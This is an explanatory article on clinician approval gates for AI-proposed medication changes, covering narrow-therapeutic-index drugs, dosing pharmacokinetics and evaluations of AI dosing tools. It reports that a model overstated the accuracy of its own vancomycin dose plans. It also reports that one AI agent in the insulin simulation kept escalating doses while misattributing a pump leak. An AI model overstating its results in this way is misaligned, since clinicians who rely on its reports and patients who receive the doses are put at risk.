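# Clinician approval of AI-recommended drug changes: approval gates, narrow-therapeutic-index drugs and dual control

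## What makes a drug change high-risk, and which drugs leave little room for error?

Clinician approval of AI-recommended drug changes is a prescribing safeguard in which software proposes a change to a patient's medicines and a doctor, pharmacist or other authorised professional decides whether it goes ahead. Computers have advised prescribers for decades. Newer systems also prepare the change, and in a few trials they carry it out. How much checking a change needs depends on how badly an error could harm the patient and how soon someone would notice, and both vary widely between drugs.

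A drug change means starting, stopping, renewing or switching a drug, or altering its dose or timing. Renewal counts because it is a decision to continue the drug, and the patient's kidney function or other medicines may have changed since the last renewal. In *The art and science of drug titration*, Caffrey and Borrelli (2020) distinguish dose adjustment from titration. A dose adjustment corrects for something known about the patient, such as poor kidney function or an interacting drug, usually in one step. Titration moves the dose up or down in stages towards a target, such as a laboratory value or relief of symptoms. Cross-titration lowers the dose of one drug in stages while raising the dose of its replacement.

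Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a warning that kidney function has fallen and the digoxin dose may now be too high. An AI agent can also act, for example by drafting the lower-dose prescription and sending it to the pharmacy. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review the recommendation before it takes effect.

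### Therapeutic index and therapeutic range

Pharmacologists express how forgiving a drug is as its therapeutic index:

therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

ED50 is the dose that produces the wanted effect in half of those who take it, and TD50 is the dose that produces a toxic effect in half. If ED50 is 10 mg and TD50 is 40 mg, the therapeutic index is their ratio, 4. The index ignores how much patients vary around those two doses, which can matter more than the ratio. If almost everyone responds at 8 to 12 mg and nobody is harmed below 30 mg, an index of 4 leaves a comfortable margin. If some patients need 30 mg and others fall ill at 15 mg, the index is still 4, but no single dose suits everybody.

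For an individual patient, clinicians use the therapeutic range, the blood levels that are high enough for the drug to work and low enough for most people to tolerate. Therapeutic drug monitoring, which means measuring drug levels in the blood to guide the dose, helps keep the patient within that range. But the range is only a guide. The Pharmaceutical Journal, a British professional journal, warns that digoxin and lithium can both cause toxicity at blood levels within the normal range. Clinicians therefore have to interpret the level alongside the patient's symptoms, which software that receives only the laboratory result cannot do.

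### How FDA defines a narrow-therapeutic-index drug

An older US regulation set a numerical cut-off. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rule: the margin is narrow when the median lethal dose is less than twice the median effective dose, or when the lowest toxic blood level is less than twice the lowest effective one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats carbamazepine and phenytoin as narrow, although on a strict reading both would fall outside this rule. In *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a training talk, FDA adviser Jiang estimates the ratio of toxic to effective levels at about 2.5 for carbamazepine, 2.7 for phenytoin and 2 for tacrolimus.

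The current definition turns on consequences. In FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), guidance for makers of generic drugs, a narrow-therapeutic-index (NTI) drug is one for which small differences in dose or blood level may lead to serious treatment failure, or to adverse reactions that threaten life or cause lasting or significant disability. FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* lists five usual features:

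- Therapeutic and toxic doses lie close together.
- Levels that are too low or too high can cause serious treatment failure or side effects.
- Clinicians monitor treatment with laboratory tests.
- Levels vary little when the same person takes the same dose again.
- Clinicians adjust the dose in very small amounts.

Jiang quantifies the last two as variation of no more than 30% within one person and dose steps of less than 20%. Variation has to be low because nobody could keep a patient within a narrow range if levels swung widely on a constant dose. Low variation also means that a real shift in the level usually has a cause, and a recent drug change is an obvious candidate.

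Whether a drug counts as having a narrow therapeutic index (NTI) depends on several features together. The epilepsy drug lamotrigine has some of them, since levels that are too low lead to treatment failure and variation within one person is only about 10%. But its toxic level is about 10 times its effective level, and clinicians do not monitor it routinely, so Jiang classes it as non-NTI. Caffrey and Borrelli explain that prescribers still raise the dose slowly, to reduce the risk of severe and sometimes fatal skin reactions. An order to go straight to an ordinary maintenance dose would therefore be dangerous, but a rule that looked only for NTI drugs would let it through.

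FDA's main use for the NTI label is in approving generics. A generic maker has to show bioequivalence, meaning that its product delivers the drug into the blood to the same extent and at the same rate as the brand. For most drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to brand must lie between 80% and 125%. For an NTI drug, FDA recommends a study in which each volunteer takes each product twice, and it scales the limits to the brand's own variability. The statistical method now sits in FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026). In simplified form the limits are:

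lower limit = exp(−1.054 × s), upper limit = exp(1.054 × s)

Here s is the standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, of the brand's levels when the same person takes it repeatedly. At 10% variability, the formula gives the limits in Jiang's talk, 90.02% to 111.08%. At 5% the limits narrow to 94.87% to 105.41%, and above about 21% they are capped at the ordinary 80% to 125%. To ensure the generic is not much more variable than the brand, the upper confidence limit for the ratio of the generic's standard deviation to the brand's must not exceed 2.5. The product must also contain 95% to 105% of the labelled amount of the drug, instead of the usual 90% to 110%.

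This matters for prescribing because switching manufacturers is itself a drug change. Two generics can each pass against the brand and still differ from one another if one is near the bottom of the permitted range and the other near the top. Liu and colleagues describe a generic tacrolimus, made by Accord Healthcare, that appeared to produce higher peak levels than the brand. FDA changed the generic's rating from AB (interchangeable with the brand) to BX (not shown to be interchangeable). The broader evidence is reassuring. Jiang reports a cohort of 17,598 new levothyroxine users in which similar proportions reached their target on generic and brand. In a second cohort, of 33,645 older people starting warfarin, there was no difference in clots, major bleeding or deaths. Both cohorts followed people starting treatment, so they are weaker evidence about stable patients who switch products.

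### High-alert medicines, and why the lists differ

A high-alert medicine is especially likely to cause serious harm when used in error, whether or not its therapeutic index is narrow. The term comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit that collects reports of medication errors. ISMP notes in *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) that mistakes with these drugs may be no more common than with others, but the consequences are worse. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the 2024 list contains 13 specific medicines and 21 classes, including insulin, opioids and antithrombotic drugs, which prevent or dissolve clots.

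ISMP compiles the list from surveys, error reports and expert review, so it includes drugs whose hazards have little to do with blood levels. In 2024 ISMP added injected tranexamic acid, which controls bleeding. Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP expands high-alert drugs list* traces many of the errors with this drug to storage problems and look-alike vials, most often of anaesthetics.

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is both an NTI drug and a high-alert drug. FDA gives it as an example of an NTI drug, and it appears by name in Health PEI's *High-Alert Medication List* (2026), a Canadian province's adaptation of the ISMP list. Insulin is high-alert, but it is missing from the examples of NTI drugs that Jiang collects from the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. One reason is that regulators use the NTI label mostly to set standards for generics, and since 2020 US law has treated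 insulin as a biological product, outside the ordinary generic route. Another is that insulin has no target blood level. Patients and nurses adjust the dose according to blood glucose, often meal by meal. A tenfold overdose, or a rapid-acting dose with no meal after it, can still cause severe low blood sugar within hours. A safety rule that covered only NTI drugs would miss insulin and most opioids.

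Regulators also disagree on which drugs count as NTI drugs. In Jiang's comparison, the European Medicines Agency gives three examples, all of which prevent organ rejection: tacrolimus, sirolimus and cyclosporine. Health Canada, which calls them "critical dose drugs", lists nine, including digoxin, lithium, phenytoin and warfarin. Japan's much longer list includes the antibiotic clindamycin and a whole class of diabetes tablets, the sulfonylureas. Levothyroxine appears only among the US examples. Liu and colleagues add that the European agency judges drugs case by case because no single criterion fits them all.

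The FDA had no comprehensive list of narrow-therapeutic-index (NTI) drugs in 2015, according to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a paper on the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The agency classed lithium as NTI at the time but left this out of its guidance on testing generic lithium. A hospital or developer therefore cannot simply copy an official list, so someone has to choose the drugs and take responsibility for the choice.

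### Six drugs with little room for error

The FDA classes all six drugs in the table as NTI. The ranges are conventional adult targets, but they vary between laboratories and guidelines. The right target for a patient depends on the illness and sometimes the stage of treatment.

| Drug and use | Test | Usual adult range | What shifts the result | Harm if too low | Harm if too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
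| Warfarin, to prevent clots | INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots | 2.0–3.0 for most uses | Inherited slow metabolism; clarithromycin; St John's wort; vitamin K in food | Clots, stroke | Major bleeding |
| Digoxin, for heart failure and fast heart rhythms | Blood level | 0.5–0.9 µg/L in heart failure; older ranges run up to 2.0 | Poor kidney function; low potassium; underactive thyroid; interacting drugs | Fast heart rate, worse heart failure | Nausea, disturbed vision, dangerous heart rhythms |
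| Lithium, for bipolar disorder | Blood level 12 hours after a dose | 0.6–1.0 mmol/L | Dehydration; change in sodium; poor kidney function; some diuretics and painkillers | Relapse into mania or depression | Coarse tremor, confusion, seizures |
| Phenytoin, for epilepsy | Total blood level | 10–20 mg/L | Small dose steps; valproate; low blood protein; liver disease | Seizures | Unsteadiness, drowsiness, confusion |
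| Tacrolimus, after a transplant | Blood level just before the next dose | About 5–15 µg/L, depending on the organ and time since surgery | Voriconazole and related antifungals; change of formulation; diarrhoea | Organ rejection | Kidney damage, tremor, infection |
| Levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid | TSH, a hormone that rises when thyroid hormone is low | 0.4–4.0 mIU/L | Calcium or iron tablets; pregnancy; change in absorption | Return of thyroid deficiency | Irregular heartbeat, bone loss |

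With most drugs the blood level rises in proportion to the dose, so a 10% increase in one brings a 10% increase in the other. Phenytoin behaves differently because the liver enzymes that remove it run close to capacity at ordinary doses. The amount they clear each day is Vmax × C / (Km + C), where C is the blood level, Vmax is the most they can clear in a day, and Km is the blood level at which they work at half that speed. The level settles when the daily dose equals the daily clearance. Solving for C gives:

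steady level = Km × dose / (Vmax − dose)

With illustrative values of 500 mg a day for Vmax and 4 mg/L for Km, a dose of 300 mg a day gives 4 × 300 / 200, or 6 mg/L, which is below the range of 10 to 20 mg/L. At 400 mg the level is 16 mg/L, inside the range. Raising the dose by another eighth, to 450 mg, more than doubles the level to 36 mg/L, far above the range. For this patient the whole range corresponds to doses between about 357 and 417 mg a day, a gap smaller than one 100 mg capsule. At 500 mg a day the formula gives no steady level, because the drug goes in at least as fast as the liver can remove it and the level keeps climbing. An approver who sees "phenytoin 400 mg to 450 mg" on a screen, with no recent level beside it, could easily take it for a minor correction.

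### Why the harm can appear days later

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug in it. After a dose change, the drug level moves halfway to its new value in one half-life, three quarters of the way in two, and about 97% of the way in five. It is then at steady state, where intake and removal balance. Digoxin has a half-life of roughly a day and a half to two days in someone with healthy kidneys, so a new dose needs a week or more to show its full effect, and longer if the kidneys are failing. Levothyroxine has a half-life of about a week, so its full effect takes more than a month.

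Warfarin adds a second delay. It blocks the production of working clotting factors but does not affect those already in the blood, which take days to disappear, so early INR results can be misleading. Liu and colleagues describe a modelling study by Hamberg and colleagues in which patients whose INR changed similarly in the first days could have markedly different long-term responses, depending on their age and genes.

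After a dose change, phenytoin takes longer to settle at a new level than its half-life at low doses would suggest, because the enzymes that remove it become saturated. Suppose the patient above goes from 400 to 450 mg a day and has a volume of distribution of 50 litres, which is plausible for an adult. By the same equation, the level would be about 18.6 mg/L after three days, still within the range. It would pass 20 mg/L on about the fifth day and 30 mg/L after nearly five weeks. A blood test on day three would make the change look right. A second increase based on that test would add to an error whose full effect had not yet appeared, so whoever approves the next change needs to see the date of the last one.

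### Stopping, delaying and adding

Stopping or delaying a drug can be dangerous, as can increasing its dose. Suddenly stopping long-term steroids can cause an adrenal crisis, a potentially fatal lack of cortisol. Abrupt withdrawal of medicines for Parkinson's disease can cause severe rigidity, fever and reduced consciousness. Even short delays in giving Parkinson's medicines matter. The Pharmaceutical Journal defines "on time" as within 30 minutes of the prescribed hour, and links late doses to falls and trouble swallowing. Any approval step that holds orders in a queue therefore has to account for the harm a delay can cause.

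Restarting a drug after a break also carries risk. A patient who has missed more than 48 hours of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, must restart at a low dose and build it up again, so renewing the previous prescription unchanged would be wrong.

An interacting drug can change a patient's exposure as much as a large dose change would, even when the original prescription is unchanged. In a crossover study of 18 healthy volunteers that Liu and colleagues cite, the antifungal voriconazole raised total exposure to immediate-release tacrolimus about sixfold and exposure to the extended-release form 2.6-fold. In the phenytoin example, a new drug that cut Vmax by a tenth, to 450 mg a day, would double the level from 16 to 32 mg/L with the dose still at 400 mg.

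A routine blood test can miss the effect of a drug change. Most phenytoin in blood is bound to protein, and only the unbound part acts. In a study of seven volunteers, adding valproate, another epilepsy drug, raised the unbound share from 9.6% to 15.6%. At a total level of 16 mg/L, which looks satisfactory, the unbound part would rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L.

A safe dose can become unsafe without any drug change for software or a clinician to review. For example, tobacco smoke speeds up some of the liver enzymes that break down clozapine and theophylline, an asthma drug. When a patient quits smoking, the enzymes slow down again, and a dose that had been right for years can become too high.

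## How often do AI systems get drug doses and medication changes wrong?

No single error rate covers AI advice on medicines, because the systems make recommendations in different ways and researchers count different things as errors. The software makes arithmetic mistakes less often than it relies on incomplete or outdated information about the patient, or recommends a sensible change but omits the steps that would make it safe. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on real patient records. It flagged every patient in whom a clinician found a problem, but got both the problems and the remedy right for only about a third of those patients.

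### How software arrives at a dose

Vancomycin, an antibiotic that hospitals give by drip for serious infections, makes a good worked example. Too little leaves the infection untreated. Too much can damage the kidneys, the same organs that clear the drug from the body. Clinicians therefore aim for a total exposure over 24 hours, which they call the AUC because it is the area under the curve of blood level against time. Once levels have settled:

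AUC = daily dose / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug each hour. At a clearance of 4 litres an hour, 2,000 mg a day gives an AUC of 500 mg·h/L, inside the usual target of 400 to 600. If failing kidneys cut clearance to 2.5 litres an hour, the same dose gives an AUC of 800. Reducing the dose to 1,250 mg a day would bring the AUC back to 500.

That division is easy, but clearance is hard to determine because no single routine test measures it, and 2,000 mg a day suits only patients whose clearance is between about 3.3 and 5 L/h. The estimate also goes out of date. In a patient with a volume of distribution of 50 litres, a fall in clearance from 4 to 2.5 L/h lengthens the half-life from about 9 hours to 14. Exposure then takes nearly three days to climb to 800, so an early blood test would show only part of the rise, as with phenytoin. *Individualized,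 dynamic, and full-course vancomycin dosing prediction* adds that the simple formula leaves out the length of each infusion and the interval between doses.

Pharmacokinetic equations, the simplest approach, estimate clearance from a few facts about the patient. The Cockcroft-Gault formula uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

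The result is 15% lower for women. For a 60-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, it is 78 mL/min. In the population model used in *Improving Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring With a Deep Learning–Based Two-Compartment Predictive Model* (2026), a typical patient's vancomycin clearance in litres an hour is 0.0396 times that result, or about 3.1 for this man. On 2,000 mg a day, his AUC would be about 650, which is already too high.

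A pharmacist can improve on that guess by using measured blood levels. In the Sawchuk-Zaske method, which *A Free Open-Source Bayesian Vancomycin Dosing App for Adults* describes as the main alternative to Bayesian software, the pharmacist calculates clearance from the patient's own results. If the level falls from 30 to 15 mg/L in 8.7 hours, the elimination rate is 0.08 per hour, and multiplying that by a volume of 50 litres gives a clearance of 4 L/h.

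Bayesian dosing software combines the two kinds of evidence. It starts from a published population model. *Application of Machine Learning Classification* explains that it then integrates the patient's height, weight, dosing history and drug levels to estimate that patient's own clearance. For example, if the population model predicts a clearance of 4 L/h, a blood level suggests 2.5 L/h, and the software gives the blood level four times as much weight on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is 4^0.2 × 2.5^0.8, or about 2.75 L/h. For an AUC of 500, the dose would be about 1,375 mg a day. Real programs do this for several quantities at once, and the weights depend on how much patients vary and how noisy the measurements are.

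Bayesian tools for vancomycin have the strongest record of any AI-related dosing method, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America prefers them in its 2020 guidelines. But the review *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that accuracy varies substantially between patient groups, and that the evidence for better clinical outcomes is less consistent than the evidence for reaching target drug exposure. *Vancomycin Dose Adjustment Guided by Therapeutic Drug Monitoring in Adult Patients* describes ordinary practice at a Vietnamese hospital, where clinicians used AUC software for 43 adults between July 2025 and March 2026. The share of patients on target rose from 53.5% to 81.4% after the first adjustment, which left nearly one in five off target. The study had no comparison group.

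Machine-learning systems learn how drug levels relate to other data in the patient's record. The neural network in *Improving Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* uses 30 laboratory tests, five vital signs and 324 medicines to estimate how quickly a patient clears vancomycin, and it revises the estimate whenever a new dose or result appears. Standard equations then convert the estimate into a predicted blood level. On data from 5,483 patients in Houston, the network's typical error (the root mean square) was 5.55 mg/L, compared with 5.65 mg/L for a simpler earlier model. An error of 5.55 mg/L is large relative to the traditional target of 10 to 20 mg/L just before the next dose.

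*Machine learning models for vancomycin dose estimation in hospitalized adults and adolescents* reviewed 12 studies and found that the models had smaller errors than conventional tools, but all 12 studies used past records. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose abstract appears in IVTeam's *Vancomycin concentration-time curves in ICU patients*, tested an intensive-care model on 2,283 patients from outside its development group. Its mean error was 35.6%, which was still lower than the classic population model's.

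A large language model, by contrast, generates text a fragment at a time, based on what its training makes likely. When a user asks for a vancomycin dose, it may write out the steps of a pharmacokinetic calculation, but nothing in its design guarantees that the final number follows from them. Developers can avoid this problem by having ordinary code do the arithmetic and the model interpret the result.

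### Correct arithmetic and wrong doses

TDM-AID, a Malaysian system for vancomycin, has that design. A calculation engine handles the pharmacokinetics, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the clinical interpretation, and a search component supplies passages from guidelines. Researchers ran it on 30 past cases from Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. Two expert pharmacists scored the output against the advice the hospital's pharmacists had originally given.

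The calculations were correct in every case. The parts that depended on GPT-4o did worse, with median scores of 83% for clinical judgement and 58% for predicting future levels. The system scored zero on when to take the next blood sample because it gave no usable time in any of the 30 cases. Its overall median score was 78%, or 73% without the calculations.

In five of the 30 cases (17%), the recommended dose broke a safety limit that the researchers had set in advance. Some doses exceeded 4 g a day. At a clearance of 4 L/h, 4 g a day gives an AUC of 1,000, and only a patient clearing at least 6.7 L/h would stay below 600. Thirty cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 34%. Newer models have superseded GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the exact rate matters less than the design flaw, which let the language model write a dangerous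 dose even though the engine had calculated correctly. A fixed limit in the software would have stopped all five doses, whichever model wrote them.

A dose can also be wrong even when every calculation is correct. *Leveraging ChatGPT for Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* (2026) used 1,000 virtual patients, all 60-year-old, 70 kg men with the same creatinine, who differed only in how their bodies handled the drug. Each started on 1,000 mg twice a day. Bayesian software estimated each man's clearance from three blood levels. The researchers then gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that estimate, the AUC formula and a procedure for choosing the dose.

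The model calculated that the new doses would put 98.8% of the patients on target. Only 71.5% were on target when the researchers simulated the effects of those doses. That was still a large improvement on the 25.5% who were on target at the starting dose, but 280 of the 285 men who missed the target were getting too much.

The cause was the clearance estimates, which were too high in many of these men. If the software estimates clearance at 4 L/h and the true value is 3, the model recommends 2,000 mg a day for a predicted AUC of 500, but the patient's actual AUC is 667. A clinician who checked the arithmetic would not find the error. The researchers had built in some of this error deliberately, by using one population model to create the patients and another to estimate their clearance. This is a fair imitation of practice, where nobody knows the true model.

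The simulation offers little reason to use a language model for this job. The researchers did not compare the model with established dosing software, which can do the same division without a language model. They also found that repeated runs on the same patient could produce different doses, though less often at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is. gpt-4o-mini is another superseded model, but a newer one would still depend on the same faulty clearance estimates.

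### Medication reviews on real NHS records

A medication review is a broader task than vancomycin dosing, which has a numerical target, because the reviewer has to decide which of a patient's drugs, if any, need changing. Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on this task using records from general practices in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England.

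The researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred met at least one of ten published indicators of risky prescribing, and another hundred resembled them in age, sex and number of drugs but met none. The last hundred also met none, and were chosen so that the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 patients because of poor data, leaving 277. The model received diagnoses, prescriptions and test results as coded entries, without the doctors' free-text notes, and it could not look anything up. One experienced clinician then marked each answer.

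The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action. It also wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 83.1%. It was less accurate about what the problems were and how to fix them. The clinician judged that it had identified all the problems, and no wrong ones, in 121 of the 206 patients, and had proposed a fully correct remedy in 71 of those.

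The model was completely right about 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but 59 of those 130 needed no change. Among patients who did need a change, it was completely right about 71 of 206 (34.5%), which is the more useful figure for anyone deciding whether to approve its recommendations.

The researchers counted 178 separate failures and sorted them by cause. Only 25 came from getting a fact wrong.

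| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without asking the specialist whether the patient's serious illness might relapse |
| Following a guideline that does not suit the patient | 49 | Restart aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old woman for whom stopping them was appropriate end-of-life care |
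| Misreading how British healthcare works | 30 | Stop a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet as a duplicate of a 2.5 mg one, when the patient needs both to make up 3.75 mg |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, as if it contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stop a woman's contraceptive pill first and discuss a replacement afterwards |

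A better prompt might have prevented some failures, but the model made the ramipril error even though the researchers had warned it that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose. Their instructions also mentioned end-of-life care.

In another case, the model recommended urgently starting insulin for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes because she had high blood sugar and her general practice record showed no insulin prescription. She must already have been taking insulin, since people with type 1 diabetes cannot live without it. A hospital clinic was supplying it, probably through a pump. If anyone had acted on the recommendation without asking her, she could have received insulin twice.

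Most of the failures would have caused little or no harm, according to a clinician who judged what would happen if someone followed each recommendation without review. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3%, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. One recommendation, to stop verapamil at once, could have caused severe harm because the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. The researchers point out that routine reviews of long-term medicines probably offer fewer chances for severe harm than urgent prescribing does, so these proportions may not apply to a hospital ward.

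The model also did worse on the patients who most need a review. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score fell from 0.83 for people taking up to four medicines to 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

The accuracy figures may be too high because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging each case. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, it repeated a flag 96.4% of the time but a verdict of "no problem" only 62.9% of the time. They calculated that a model this inconsistent should agree with a clinician on whether a problem exists in at most 87.8% of cases. The actual figure was 95.7%, which suggests that seeing the answer swayed the clinician.

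However, the test put the model at a disadvantage in some respects. The prompt pushed it to be decisive, and it had no way to request missing information. Stronger models have since superseded it. The other open models the researchers tried, including two from Google, all did worse. The original model scored slightly lower at its highest reasoning setting than at medium because it raised more false alarms.

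### Recent models on simulated insulin patients

Published dosing tests of late-2026 models are scarce. The main one, *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested five language models on managing simulated people with type 1 diabetes for three days at a time. Acting as an AI agent, each model checked readings about once an hour and set insulin doses through a simulated pump. The 212 tasks included unreported meals, exercise, illness, leaking pumps and faulty glucose sensors.

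The score runs from 0 to 100. Half of it is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 4 and 8 mmol/L, a narrower range than doctors usually ask for. Avoiding low glucose counts for 35% and steadiness for 15%. The baseline for comparison was OpenAPS, an open-source program that used fixed rules to adjust insulin every 15 minutes.

| Controller | Score | Time in target band |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6% |
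| OpenAPS (rules) | 71.2 | 51.6% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0% |

One recent model scored a little over two points higher than the rules, and four scored lower. All five did better than a conventional schedule of background and mealtime insulin, which scored 61.2.

Some episodes went worse than the averages suggest. In one task, a teenage girl's pump repeatedly leaked at the point where insulin enters the skin. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the infusion set about 13 hours after the leak began, and insulin delivery recovered from 15% to 100%. When the leak came back on each of the next two days, Claude attributed the high glucose to food or changing insulin needs and kept ordering more insulin. It made 60 dose requests over the three days but changed the set only once. Her glucose was in the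 target range 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS.

Better information raised scores more than checking more often did. In another leak scenario, the hourly agent scored 55.2 with device readings alone and 98.4 when it also received written reports about meals and events. Checking every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added 10.5 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so they are suggestive at best, but they are consistent with the NHS result, where missing context also caused most of the problems.

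The simulated patients can have only the kinds of problems the simulator's designers thought of, and Li and colleagues accept that the differences between the simulator and real bodies limit what we can infer about patients from the scores.

### Trials with real patients

AI-guided insulin adjustment has done well in randomised trials, though these tested machine-learning and other specialised systems rather than general language models. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying et al., 2025) compared one such system, iNCDSS, with senior endocrinologists in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes. The trial ran on the wards of three hospitals from October 2021 to September 2022 (Epocrates, *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, 2025).

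Patients whose doses came from the system spent 76.4% of the time in the standard glucose range, compared with 73.6% for the specialists' patients. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). By the trial's standard, the system was no worse than the specialists, but the result does not show that it was better. Treatment lasted five days, and AJMC (2025) notes that all the hospitals were in China.

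Other trials followed patients at home. A 2020 trial by Nimri and colleagues gave 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes either automated advice or a doctor's advice on their pump settings. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* records that after six months the automated advice was no worse, with fewer severe adverse events. A University of Virginia algorithm sent people with type 2 diabetes a weekly dose recommendation. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) reports that their time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, while that of people who monitored themselves rose from 50.2% to 55.3%. The gain is large, but many people who adjust insulin alone do it too cautiously or not at all, so comparing the algorithm with a doctor would have been a harder test.

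These trials measured average glucose control, not how many individual recommendations were wrong. They are also too small to rule out rare cases of serious harm. If half of the 149 hospital patients were in the AI group and none of them was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 4%.

The largest real-world test of a language model that Normand and colleagues mention covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had a GPT-4o-based assistant made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, and the researchers detected no case in which its advice caused harm. The assistant checked decisions that clinicians were already making, which is a safer role than proposing drug changes. GPT-4o has since been superseded, so a current model might help more.

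### The errors a reviewer should expect

A plausible dosing error is harder to catch than an extreme one, such as TDM-AID's 4 g doses. In the NHS study, the model recommended lowering a 68-year-old man's dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, because his creatinine was 135 µmol/L. The guideline requires a further criterion, such as age over 80 or weight below 60 kg, but the model did not apply this requirement. A reviewer could easily approve such a change because a lower dose looks cautious, but it would have left the patient with less protection against a stroke.

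When a model lacks or overlooks context, it can make wrong recommendations that look reasonable on their own. In one case, a 95-year-old man appeared to be taking two drugs of the same type, ramipril and quinapril, and the model warned of low blood pressure and kidney injury. According to a note on the prescription, ramipril was only a substitute until quinapril came back into stock. The clinician, who had the same record as the model, caught the mistake, but an approver who read only the model's summary could easily have missed it. Sometimes the missing fact isn't in the record, as with the woman whose insulin came from a hospital clinic, and the approver has to ring the patient.

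When a model misses a problem, the clinician reviewing its output sees no recommendation to object to. In 28 of the 206 NHS patients with a problem, everything the model raised was correct, but it missed something else. For example, it missed that one man on methotrexate was no longer taking the folic acid that protects against its side effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, found the same pattern when they gave four difficult cases to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, all now superseded. The best answers were correct but incomplete, and having several AI "specialists" discuss the case did no better than a single model. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* recommends using general-purpose models only as a first filter for obvious rule violations, with pharmacists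 reviewing complex and high-risk prescriptions themselves.

Timing errors can make a correct change unsafe. The NHS model recommended that a 76-year-old woman stop amitriptyline at once, when she should have tapered it. Follow-up is just as easy to get wrong. One of Wu and colleagues' cases involves a woman on warfarin who needs an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. If she has to take that antibiotic, the reference answer is to cut the warfarin dose by 10% to 20%, test her INR between day three and day five, and keep monitoring. A recommendation that gave only the new dose would look complete, so she might not be called back for the test.

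## How does software hold a drug change until a clinician approves it?

An approval gate keeps a proposed drug change from taking effect until an authorised person approves it. The AI's proposal enters the prescribing system as a record that the pharmacy cannot act on, and it becomes an order only when a clinician signs it. Health-record systems already have a place for such records, and most large ones can exchange data through FHIR, a standard that HL7 maintains. HL7's *Medication request intent* distinguishes a "proposal", which doesn't authorise anyone to act, from an "order", which does. HL7 also gives each prescription a status, such as "draft" for one that still needs sign-off or a decision-support check. In the NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource*, a draft has not yet gone to the pharmacy, while an active order is one the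 pharmacy has received and accepted.

For example, a 70-year-old man with heart failure and a lean weight of 70 kg takes 250 µg of digoxin every morning. His blood digoxin level is 0.9 µg/L, the top of the usual range for heart failure. He is in hospital with a life-threatening heart rhythm, and on Friday afternoon his cardiologist starts amiodarone, which controls the rhythm but also raises digoxin levels. His kidney function is also falling, with creatinine up from 1.0 to 2.3 mg/dL. An AI agent that reads his record proposes halving the digoxin to 125 µg a day.

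### From proposal to order

The agent has to state the change as data, with separate fields for the drug, old dose, new dose, route, frequency, start time and reason. It has to give the new dose as an amount, such as "digoxin 125 µg once a day, replacing 250 µg", so that the instruction is safe to process twice. If the instruction were "halve the digoxin" and a network fault made the system repeat it, the dose would fall to 62.5 µg. The new order also has to cancel the old one in the same step, because the patient would get 375 µg a day if both stayed active.

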